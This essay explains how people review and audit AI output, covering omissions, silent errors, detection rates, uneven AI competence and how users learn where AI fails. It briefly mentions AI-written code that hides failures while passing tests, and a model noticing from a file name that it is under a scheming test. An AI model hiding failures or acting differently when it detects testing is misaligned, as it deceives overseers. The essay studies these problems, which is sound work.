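# Auditing and reviewing AI work for unexpected failures, and how people learn where AI goes wrong

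## What it means to review and to audit the work of an AI

AI systems now draft clinical notes, legal filings, software, news summaries and business reports, and in many workplaces a person is supposed to check the result before anyone relies on it. A survey by the software company Workday, reported in Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), found that employees spend nearly 40% of the hours AI saves them on rewriting, fact-checking and correcting. In a survey of 8,316 workers by Use.AI, described in TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, 34% said they pass AI work on unchecked, and 58% said there are no rules for checking it. Both surveys come from vendors and rely on self-reports, so the figures are rough.

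*Reviewing* an AI's work means examining one output before anyone uses it, while *auditing* means examining a set of outputs or decisions to learn how often, where and for whom they fail. Social Europe's *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* recounts that in September 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG ran an AI-written summary reporting that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. Haaland had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. At the Norwegian papers the article's author works with, an editor now reviews every summary before publication. A newspaper could also audit its summaries by comparing 500 of them with the original articles and counting how many are wrong in each section.

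An editor who reviews and an auditor who counts can both work carefully but look only for the kinds of mistake they already have in mind. Looking for other kinds is a separate activity, the search for *failure modes*, which are recurring ways of going wrong rather than single errors. For example, someone at VG might write test articles to find out which other words the model misreads. A failure mode that nobody had planned to check for is an *unanticipated failure*. The older machine-learning literature uses "unknown unknown" for a related case, an error that a model makes with high confidence.

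### What can be wrong with an output

An *error of commission* is something wrong in the output, and an *error of omission* is something missing that should be there. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, shows why the difference matters to a reviewer. A lawyer can detect a fabricated citation by searching for the case in a database, but if the AI system missed a controlling precedent, nothing in the output indicates the omission. The paper concludes that only redoing the research would reveal it, and that reading the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

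*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the chart said "moderate", an error of commission with obvious consequences for treatment. But when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. The physicians' comments may understate how much more common omissions are, since physicians can only report the omissions they notice.

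Evidence is mixed on whether omissions are also harder to catch. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviewed decades of research on human error and concluded that people detect omissions at very low rates, especially when the omission comes from misreading the situation. But when Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, the reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). One study of short messages doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that the legal paper's "even in principle" is too strong, at least where the reviewer has the source material and knows what a complete answer contains.

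All these judgements need a *ground truth*, the correct answer used to judge the output. For a news summary it is the article, and for a sum it is the recalculated sum. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that open-ended outputs such as long texts or code often have no single correct answer. Two competent reviewers may then disagree about whether there is an error, and an auditor has to decide what qualifies as an error before counting errors.

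Some errors are easy to notice because a program crashes or a total doesn't add up, but a *silent error* triggers no warning, failed test or visible oddity. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes the typical form in software. When an operation fails, the code suppresses the failure and keeps running in a degraded state. It still compiles, passes its tests and returns a value, but it no longer upholds a guarantee that the designers wrote into the system.

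Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure something close to this in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had an AI model label the conversations, and it marked 63% as containing some failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. That figure should be read with care because most of the conversations consisted of a single question, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the figure was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. However, no users replied to the new answers, so there is better evidence that failures became less common than that they stayed invisible.

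*Prevalence* is the share of outputs that contain an error, and the *detection rate* is the share of real errors that a reviewer catches. Prevalence depends heavily on what counts as an output. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence for invented content, a 40-sentence note would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰) of containing at least one such error if the errors fell independently. In practice errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower the figure, but a small rate per sentence can still mean a large rate per document. Panko found the same with spreadsheets. People get about 4% of cells wrong in laboratory tasks, and intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them.

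*From Process to Evidence* objects that statistics of this kind do not apply to a generated document, because it is one particular piece of writing and not a sample from a closed collection. The objection is fair when a lawyer reviews a single brief, since knowing that 2% of briefs are wrong does not tell the lawyer whether this one is. But a firm that receives a thousand briefs has a collection of known size, and can audit it to estimate what share is wrong.

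### Checks designed for human error

Institutions have had centuries to study human mistakes and develop checks for them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives some examples. Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who repeats one task for too long starts making mistakes, and hospital staff count the instruments after surgery because surgeons sometimes leave one inside the patient. These checks take little effort because each targets a mistake that people already know to look for.

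Double-entry bookkeeping works this way. The bookkeeper records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so the two totals must agree. An error on one side makes the totals differ, and the size of the difference can hint at the cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits, for example, always gives a difference divisible by nine, so writing 72 as 27 puts the totals 45 apart. The method doesn't catch a transaction left out entirely or the same wrong amount entered on both sides, because the totals still agree.

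The extra digit at the end of many identification numbers is a clearer example of how designers fit a check to the mistakes they expect. In the 1960s the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff studied about 12,000 real errors in numbers from the Dutch postal system. In 79% of them a single digit was wrong, and in another 10% two neighbouring digits had swapped places. He then designed a check digit that catches every error of either type.

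Proofreading and the second signature are less mathematical. A proofreader traditionally compares the typeset page with the manuscript, so the correct text is at hand, and knows that typesetters drop lines and transpose letters. People require a second signature in the hope that two reviewers will not overlook the same thing. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors and their misses are independent, 36% of errors get past both. If they share a blind spot, the second reviewer catches far fewer of the errors the first missed.

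People still miss many errors when they check human work, despite long experience of doing so. In the studies Panko collected, proofreaders caught 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of harder ones, and participants inspecting spreadsheets caught 60% of the errors on average. A single inspector reading a module of computer code caught 20% to 40%, which is why software firms that take inspection seriously use teams of three to five or more. Long experience does give an organisation a decent idea of where to focus its checking, such as on work by tired employees or new recruits, unfamiliar tasks, and long columns of figures.

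Reviewers have a much weaker idea of where to expect mistakes when the work comes from an AI system. Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and often come with an admission of ignorance, whereas a language model can fail on something trivial in the same confident tone it uses for a correct answer. Others call this pattern jagged performance, meaning strong results on some tasks and failures on others that look similar to people. Schneier and Sanders's essay dates from January 2025 and argues from examples, so it cannot show how scattered the errors of current models are. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the same worry about newer models and calls such errors "alien mistakes". Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with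 tools before it returns a result, has to build a test of whether another model is covertly pursuing hidden aims. The agent might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read from the name that it is being tested. The name is easy to fix, but a human colleague would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer has little reason to look at file names. *AIRA* makes the same point about code review, where reviewers formed their habits on the work of human programmers, who do not hide failures at the same rate or in the same form as AI systems.

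### A thousand reports

A worked example with invented numbers makes the problem easier to handle. An AI system writes 1,000 reports, and 20 of them contain a serious error, so prevalence is 2%. A reviewer reads them all and catches 40% of the serious errors. That removes 8 bad reports and lets 12 through. The organisation accepts 992 reports, of which 12, or about 1.2%, are wrong. With prevalence *p* and detection rate *d*, the share of accepted reports that are wrong is

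*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*),

which for small *p* is close to *p*(1 − *d*). The formula leaves out false alarms, the sound reports that a reviewer wrongly rejects. They cost time without adding to the 12.

The assumed detection rate of 40% is not especially pessimistic. It is at the top of Panko's range for single code inspectors, below his average for spreadsheets, and somewhat above the rate the physicians achieved on AI-drafted messages. The reviewer would miss 14 errors at a rate of 30% and 8 at 60%.

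Things look better to the reviewer than they are, because the reviewer remembers the 8 errors they caught and has no trace of the 12 they missed. Panko observes that people take pride in the errors they fix and don't know how many remain. Someone who estimated prevalence from the reviewer's log would get 0.8%. To count all 20 errors, an auditor would have to establish the ground truth for accepted reports as well as rejected ones. Collections of incidents also leave out undetected failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working agent system, acknowledges that it could include only failures that had been detected by the time the study ended.

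The 40% could also arise in two very different ways. The reviewer may have a 40% chance of catching any given error, or 10 of the 20 errors may be of a familiar kind that the reviewer catches 80% of the time, and the other 10 of a kind the reviewer never looks for. Either way, the reviewer catches 8 errors and misses 12. But in the second case, telling the reviewer to be more careful would barely help, because even catching every familiar error would leave 10 bad reports accepted.

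An organisation that wants fewer than 12 bad reports can reduce the errors, improve the detection, or learn where to look. Each remedy can bring the number down to 6:

| Change to the example | Serious errors | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| The system makes half as many errors | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The reviewer catches 70% on every report | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| The reviewer knows that 15 of the errors lie in 100 recognisable reports, and catches 80% there and 40% elsewhere | 20 | 14 | 6 |

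Reducing the number of errors usually takes a better model, which is up to the developer. Improving detection across the board means a slower and more expensive reading of all 1,000 reports. Knowing where to look confines that reading to 100 of them, but somebody has to discover what those 100 have in common, and the discovery has to stay true. If the developer replaces the model and the errors shift to other kinds of report, the reviewer will keep reading the original kind closely while the detection rate falls back towards 40%.

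No one can write the complete list in advance either. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is true of agents by design, because developers build them to act flexibly across tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure. They conclude that people must supervise agents while they run, since reviewing only the finished output would miss too much. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, the least demanding of the three remedies depends on knowledge that organisations mostly have about people but mostly lack about AI systems. This raises two questions: how can anyone find the failures that nobody expected, and do the people who work with these systems, and the institutions that employ them, get better at expecting them?

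## How the errors of AI systems are distributed

Schneier and Sanders think that AI errors mostly don't follow patterns that would tell a reviewer where to look. A person who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, but Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread much more evenly across subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident in both answers.

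The essay concedes that models share some weaknesses with people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as rewording an opinion poll changes people's answers. Some models also retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, much as people do. The claim that errors are spread evenly is easy to test, because if it were true, a model would fail as often on questions that people find easy as on those they find hard.

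### Do models fail where people fail?

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared human annotators with thirteen image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories such as cat, truck and frog. The classifiers learned from the annotators' labels, including the mistakes, but were still more accurate, scoring 84.5% to 90% compared with about 82% for the annotators. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other, but different mistakes from people. This held even when the classifiers were trained on different annotators' labels or had different network designs, so neither shared labels nor a shared design can fully explain the similarity.

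The researchers then ranked the images by difficulty in two ways. When they ranked them by how many classifiers got them right, human accuracy barely changed across the ranking. When they ranked them by how long people spent on them, or how much people disagreed, both people and machines did worse on the harder images. These seemingly conflicting results can both hold if machines fail on much of what people find hard and also on many images that people find easy. Reviewers would then have good reason to check hard cases, but couldn't assume that the AI had handled the easy ones correctly.

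The human data in this comparison are weak, though. An error rate of 18% is high for telling a frog from a truck, so people probably made some of the errors through carelessness. No classifier would reproduce those errors, so they would make human and classifier mistakes look more different than they are.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a similar pattern in 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks, and rated each item's difficulty by how likely people thought a person was to fail it. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in nearly every case, which is evidence against an even spread of errors. However, the models still made errors at almost every level of difficulty, however low. A model that could add 50-digit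 numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and only a little on easy ones.

Those models are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested newer models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which they had the error rates of hundreds of thousands of students. With extended reasoning, three leading models of late 2025 scored 99.4% (Gemini 3 Pro), 93.2% (GPT-5.1) and 87.6% (Claude Opus 4.5). Across all the models tested, the students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in accuracy between problems when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. Part of that drop may simply reflect how few errors remained.

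Reasoning also introduced some errors on easier problems. Among the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B solved 11 without reasoning but failed them with it. Models with similar scores could also have different weaknesses. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning mostly removed failures on the problems that students found hardest, whereas in Claude Sonnet 4, which reached comparable accuracy, it helped more on the easy ones. An upgrade can therefore change which problems a model fails even when its overall score hardly changes.

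Other recent comparisons cover different tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 questions about the most likely explanation for something. People scored 48.7% on questions that at least three quarters of the models failed and 84.6% on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) looked at physical reasoning about videos, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) looked at code deliberately made hard to read. The table shows how closely the models' difficulties followed people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The exam figures are the square roots of the shares given above.

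| Task | AI systems | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the likeliest explanation | Several models, averaged | 0.67 |
| Korean exam, answering at once | Many models, averaged | 0.52 |
| Korean exam, after reasoning | Many models, averaged | 0.42 |
| Physical reasoning about videos | Several models | 0.38 |
| Hard-to-read code | Four small reasoning models | 0.30 to 0.47 |
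| Hard-to-read code | Coding and instruction-following models | Near zero |

Most of these correlations are well above zero, so calling the errors "evenly distributed" is too strong. But a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. Averaging over many models also hides the peculiarities of each one, so a single model would probably follow human difficulty less closely than the top rows suggest. Some exceptions are extreme. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of people found the word "loll", while the models missed it 98% of the time.

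Models often get the same items wrong. In the video study, of the items that at least one of two models got wrong, both got 41% wrong on average. For a model paired with people, the overlap was 26%. The errors therefore have a pattern, which is easier to see by comparing models with each other than by asking what a person would find difficult.

Some AI errors also resemble human ones in kind. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They had a language model propose small edits to the correct rule, and kept the edits that reproduced exactly the wrong answer a person or a model had given. They found such edits for about half of the human errors and about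 half of the model errors. Both people and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. One participant's answer matched the rule "take the rightmost object", which fitted the first two examples, when the correct rule was "take the least common object". The method can only find mistakes that come from rules similar to the correct one, so the other half of the errors could still be as strange as Schneier and Sanders suggest.

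### Signs of doubt

The claim that AI errors come without signs of doubt has better support, at least for older language models. Zhou and colleagues counted how often models avoided a question, either by declining to answer or by producing something that wasn't an answer. Early models did this often. Later ones did it much less, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that early models had avoided. Models also didn't reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder, which a person who knew their limits would do. The video study similarly found that newer systems often had high confidence where people were uncertain.

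Image classifiers are a partial exception. They attach a confidence score to each answer, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose steeply with that score. People were more accurate than the classifiers on the images with the lowest scores. A system can thus produce a score that helps identify likely errors, but a reviewer who receives only a fluent paragraph of text may never see it.

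### Longer tasks

The time a task takes a skilled person also partly predicts whether AI will fail at it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds that AI agents complete software tasks less often the longer those tasks take people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that the length of task a leading model completes half the time has risen from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

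The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results fit a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Under this model, a long task is more likely to fail than a short one, but a reviewer has no reason to suspect one step more than another.

Mineault and colleagues checked the rule, which assumes a constant risk of failure per step, against newer models. It implies that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.3 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For models from GPT-4 onwards the ratio is about 0.2, so success drops from 80% to 50% when a task becomes five times longer. For people the ratio is 0.04, so the same drop takes a task twenty-five times longer. Models thus do somewhat better on long tasks than the rule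 predicts, though their success still falls much faster with length than people's does. Task length therefore predicts a model's failures better than a person's. These curves compare success across tasks of different lengths and don't show where in a task the agent went wrong.

### Gaps in what a model gets right

Many AI failures are not explained by how difficult a task is or how much human effort it takes, and the most troublesome occur on tasks that look just like ones the system handles well. The best-known demonstration is a field experiment with management consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023). *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) summarises the result: AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Models have changed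 a great deal since 2023, so those particular tasks may no longer cause trouble, but users still have to distinguish the tasks AI helps with from similar ones where it makes their work worse.

Gans, an economist, built a mathematical model of this problem in which all the tasks a user might bring lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points on the line, the AI system has the correct answer. Everywhere else, it estimates by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side. The true answers wander at random (as a Brownian motion), so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers can differ.

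For a task at position *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error across the gap is a sixth of its length, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error. A user whose question falls in the gap sees only an answer, with no indication of how far away the nearest known point is.

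Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge, whose pylons represent the known points. Its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, and the longer a span, the more it sags. An engineer who averages the spans gets (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 metres. But a person walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under their feet averages

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

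If an average over 6 metres is unsafe, the bridge is safe by the engineer's average but unsafe by the walker's. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It arises because someone who arrives at a random place is more likely to land in a long interval than in a short one. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, gives the same kind of average as the engineer's if it has one question from each gap. The average error on the benchmark would be 5/6, or about 0.83, while users whose tasks fall evenly along the line would see an average error of 6.8/6, or about 1.13.

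The difference between the average gap that users meet and the ordinary average depends on how uneven the gaps are. The average gap that users meet is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. The two averages would be the same if all the gaps were equal, and users would meet gaps twice as long as the ordinary average if the known points fell at random.

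The formula also shows why a better model can remain just as uneven. Splitting every span in half doubles the number of pylons and leaves spans of 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres, but the engineer's average also halves, to 2.5, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the builders instead put all the new pylons into the long spans, each 8-metre span would become three spans of about 2.7 metres, and the walker's average would fall further, to about 2.5. But this requires someone to have found the long gaps, and in Gans's model users can find them only slowly.

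Gans offers a theory, not a measurement, so how far any of this applies to real systems depends on a few assumptions. The two most important are that benchmarks and users sample tasks differently, and that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. A benchmark that drew its questions at random from users' actual tasks would give 6.8 and understate nothing. Training data come largely from what people write about, so common tasks probably lie where known points are dense. In that case most users would meet shorter gaps than the model predicts, and people with unusual tasks would meet longer ones.

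Other assumptions matter less. The exact error formula depends on the answers wandering randomly, but the paradox requires only that gaps vary in length and that longer gaps have more error. Real tasks don't lie on a line, but Gans shows that users still land disproportionately in the largest gaps when there are more dimensions. The assumption that the system makes no errors at its known points is a stronger simplification. It rules out cases like the sum that the system gets wrong in one wording and right in another, unless each wording counts as a separate task.

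### Where the unevenness comes from

Gans takes the gaps as given, while Mineault and colleagues propose that they arise because training data record what people produce but very little of the thinking behind it. They asked three leading models to build a web page for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but most often the endgames were invalid. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn to move. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught this, but the model never used it to check the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would make sure the exercises worked. Mineault and colleagues attribute the failure to missing metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own work, which people practise mostly in private and rarely write down.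 The example is consistent with their explanation but does not test it, because they did not train a model on the missing kind of data to see whether the failures went away.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, preprint, October 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a different cause. The experiment uses a small artificial game in which the correct answer is always known. In each round, four weights go into five slots, and the total in slot 1 determines whether the round is "low", "neutral" or "high". A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. The switch determines how likely each category is in the next round, and a neural network has to predict those probabilities. To predict them well, the network must first work out the total in slot 1, but training rewards only the final prediction.

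The networks learned that step unevenly. A simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from a network's internal state in 97% to 98% of cases. The other four totals, which are never needed for the prediction, became harder to read than before training. The average prediction error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set, but on some specially constructed sequences the networks' errors were about as large as if they had the switch in the wrong position. When networks in a later version of the experiment put a round in the wrong category, the total was nearly always close to a cutoff. In one network, this was true of 57 of the 58 misread combinations of totals.

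Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time. Some networks had also learned to output the totals but didn't use them in their predictions. Feeding that output into the prediction cut the misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. When the networks received the exact totals from outside, they misread at most 2 combinations if each possible value had a separate input, but between 10 and 317 if the totals were given as plain numbers. A component that had computed every total correctly no longer did so after a single further training step aimed only at the final prediction. The training data were the same within each comparison, so gaps in coverage of the kind Gans describes cannot explain these differences. A system trained on enough examples may still fail because it computes an intermediate step imprecisely, doesn't use it, or loses it in later training.

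The networks had only about 40,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while large language models have billions. Tsiokos trained just three networks per condition, all on variants of one game, and leaves open whether larger systems fail for the same reasons. The explanation is incomplete even for these small networks, since some that received the exact totals still made errors, and 19 of the 42 failed sequences that Tsiokos examined closely remain unexplained.

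## What people infer from an AI's successes and failures

Reviewers expect an AI system to do better at some things than at others, even when they have no list of its weak points. These expectations, which make up their *mental model* of the system, come largely from the few answers they have already seen.

People are used to forming such expectations about each other. A teacher expects a pupil who can't add two fractions to struggle with equations too, and expects one who solves a difficult equation to be able to add fractions, because people who fail an easy task usually fail harder ones. Many exam designers build this assumption into their statistics through *item response theory*, which assigns each person an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

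The rule works only if everyone finds roughly the same questions hard. The questions AIs get wrong only partly match the ones people find hard, so failing an easy question is weaker evidence about an AI than about a person.

### How far one failure should move a belief

Suppose an observer is 80% sure that an AI system is strong, and then sees it fail an easy task. The observer assumes that strong systems fail such tasks 2% of the time and weak ones 40%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is strong is now

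(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.016 / 0.096 ≈ 17%.

If strong systems actually fail easy tasks 10% of the time and weak ones 20%, the same calculation gives a chance of 0.08 / 0.12, or about 67%, that the system is strong. The observer's arithmetic was correct, but the assumed failure rates of 2% and 40%, which might be reasonable for people, were wrong. The table shows what the observer would conclude from other results, again with invented rates.

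| What the observer sees | Rate for strong systems | Rate for weak systems | Belief that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Success on an easy task | 98% | 60% | 87% |
| Failure on a hard task | 60% | 90% | 73% |
| Success on a hard task | 40% | 10% | 94% |
| Failure on an easy task, with the true rates | 10% | 20% | 67% |

Successes on easy tasks and failures on hard ones barely change the observer's estimate of the system's ability, since both are common whatever that ability is. The failure on an easy task also lowers the observer's expectations for other work. With the hard-task rates in the table, the observer at first expects the system to succeed on 34% of hard tasks. After the easy-task failure, the observer expects 15%, when 30% would be justified.

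### Experiments with mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that AI finds hard whatever people find hard.

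Researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test to ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and the average adult solved 67%. The researchers measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. This barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve the problem, and ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

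In the first experiment, 911 participants tried a set of problems and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their average estimates were about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy ones and too pessimistic for the hard ones. Another 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved the problems, and their average estimates fell from 85% for the easiest to 30% for the hardest. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may partly reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics in general, since estimates from the participants who were most optimistic about people showed a similarly small drop.

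Participants also estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its result on a second problem, and revised their estimate. Consistent with the rule, a success raised estimates more when the second problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. Calculated from the regression results, the difference between easy and hard problems was about 13 percentage points after a success and 5 after a failure. In the invented example, failing an easy task lowers expected success on hard tasks 17 points more than failing a hard one, so these participants applied the rule to failures much more weakly than the imaginary observer.

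A second experiment tested whether people would still project human difficulty onto the AI after seeing many results. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the outcome each time. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy set to people and the hard set to the AI. Someone who fully projects human difficulty cannot settle on that policy, because they would infer that an AI that does better than people on hard problems has more ability and so does better on easy ones too.

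Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed. They introduced it to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and an animated typing effect, and to another 58 as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15% of the second. In the first group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the second. The "black box" label also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in how many chose it for both sets remained after a statistical adjustment for those expectations.

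How the AI was presented affected participants' choices, but most chose the best policy even with Morgan. Using the AI for everything was also only slightly worse than the best policy. Over ten problems of each kind, the best policy yields 14.4 correct answers on average, the AI alone 13.2, and people alone 10.1. In an earlier sample of 309, participants also chose the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but they didn't choose the best policy more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which set was harder for people, so for the later sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

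Both experiments used ChatGPT's answers from 2023. Later models do fail somewhat more often on tasks that people find harder, as the correlations in the previous section showed, so some projection would be justified for them. The best of them also solve nearly all school mathematics problems, so repeating the experiments today would require different tasks to find enough failures.

### A chatbot for parents

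Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared one whose answer people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat or discuss the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

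The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same thing in different words and both received useless answers. They kept five pairs in which parents rated the two answers equally useless but considered one a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. They showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable failures, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

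Unreasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) had used Dewey. These numbers are small, so the effect on beliefs is much better established than the effect on use.

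It is harder to judge whether the participants overreacted. Dewey makes mistakes like confusing car seats with baby food because of how it matches text, and users find most of its answers useful, so these mistakes are a misleading sign that it is confused about much else. But participants who didn't know how Dewey worked had some reason to draw that conclusion, because it might well be true of a person who made the same mistake.

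In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raux suggested that developers might train models to avoid the errors that damage trust most, instead of only raising the share of good answers. That might keep people from abandoning a useful system, but it could make reviewing harder, since a reviewer is more likely to notice an answer about baby food than a plausible misunderstanding.

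A more recent experiment gives projection less support. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether an AI's errors fell on easy or hard tasks. Participants used the AI less when they saw more errors, but the difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference. An exploratory analysis found that difficulty mainly affected participants who rarely consume content about AI. Perhaps people who follow the subject have learned to expect odd failures, but exploratory findings often don't replicate. A small effect on beliefs also might not change how much people use a system.

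### Which other tasks a result seems to bear on

Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory experiments used only school mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise across subjects. It defines a *human generalisation function*, which describes how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly depends on how the model answered another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and then estimated again.

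The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, shouldn't affect anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change beliefs, and used more of those as the survey went on. By BERT's estimates, people change their minds after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, which fits the idea that failures carry more weight.

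People generalised in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. GPT-4, which was given only ten examples, did so 64% of the time.

These generalisations can make a more capable model worse in practice, because people use them to decide which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions, and gets 100 right answers. The user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets the 100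 single-variable questions wrong.

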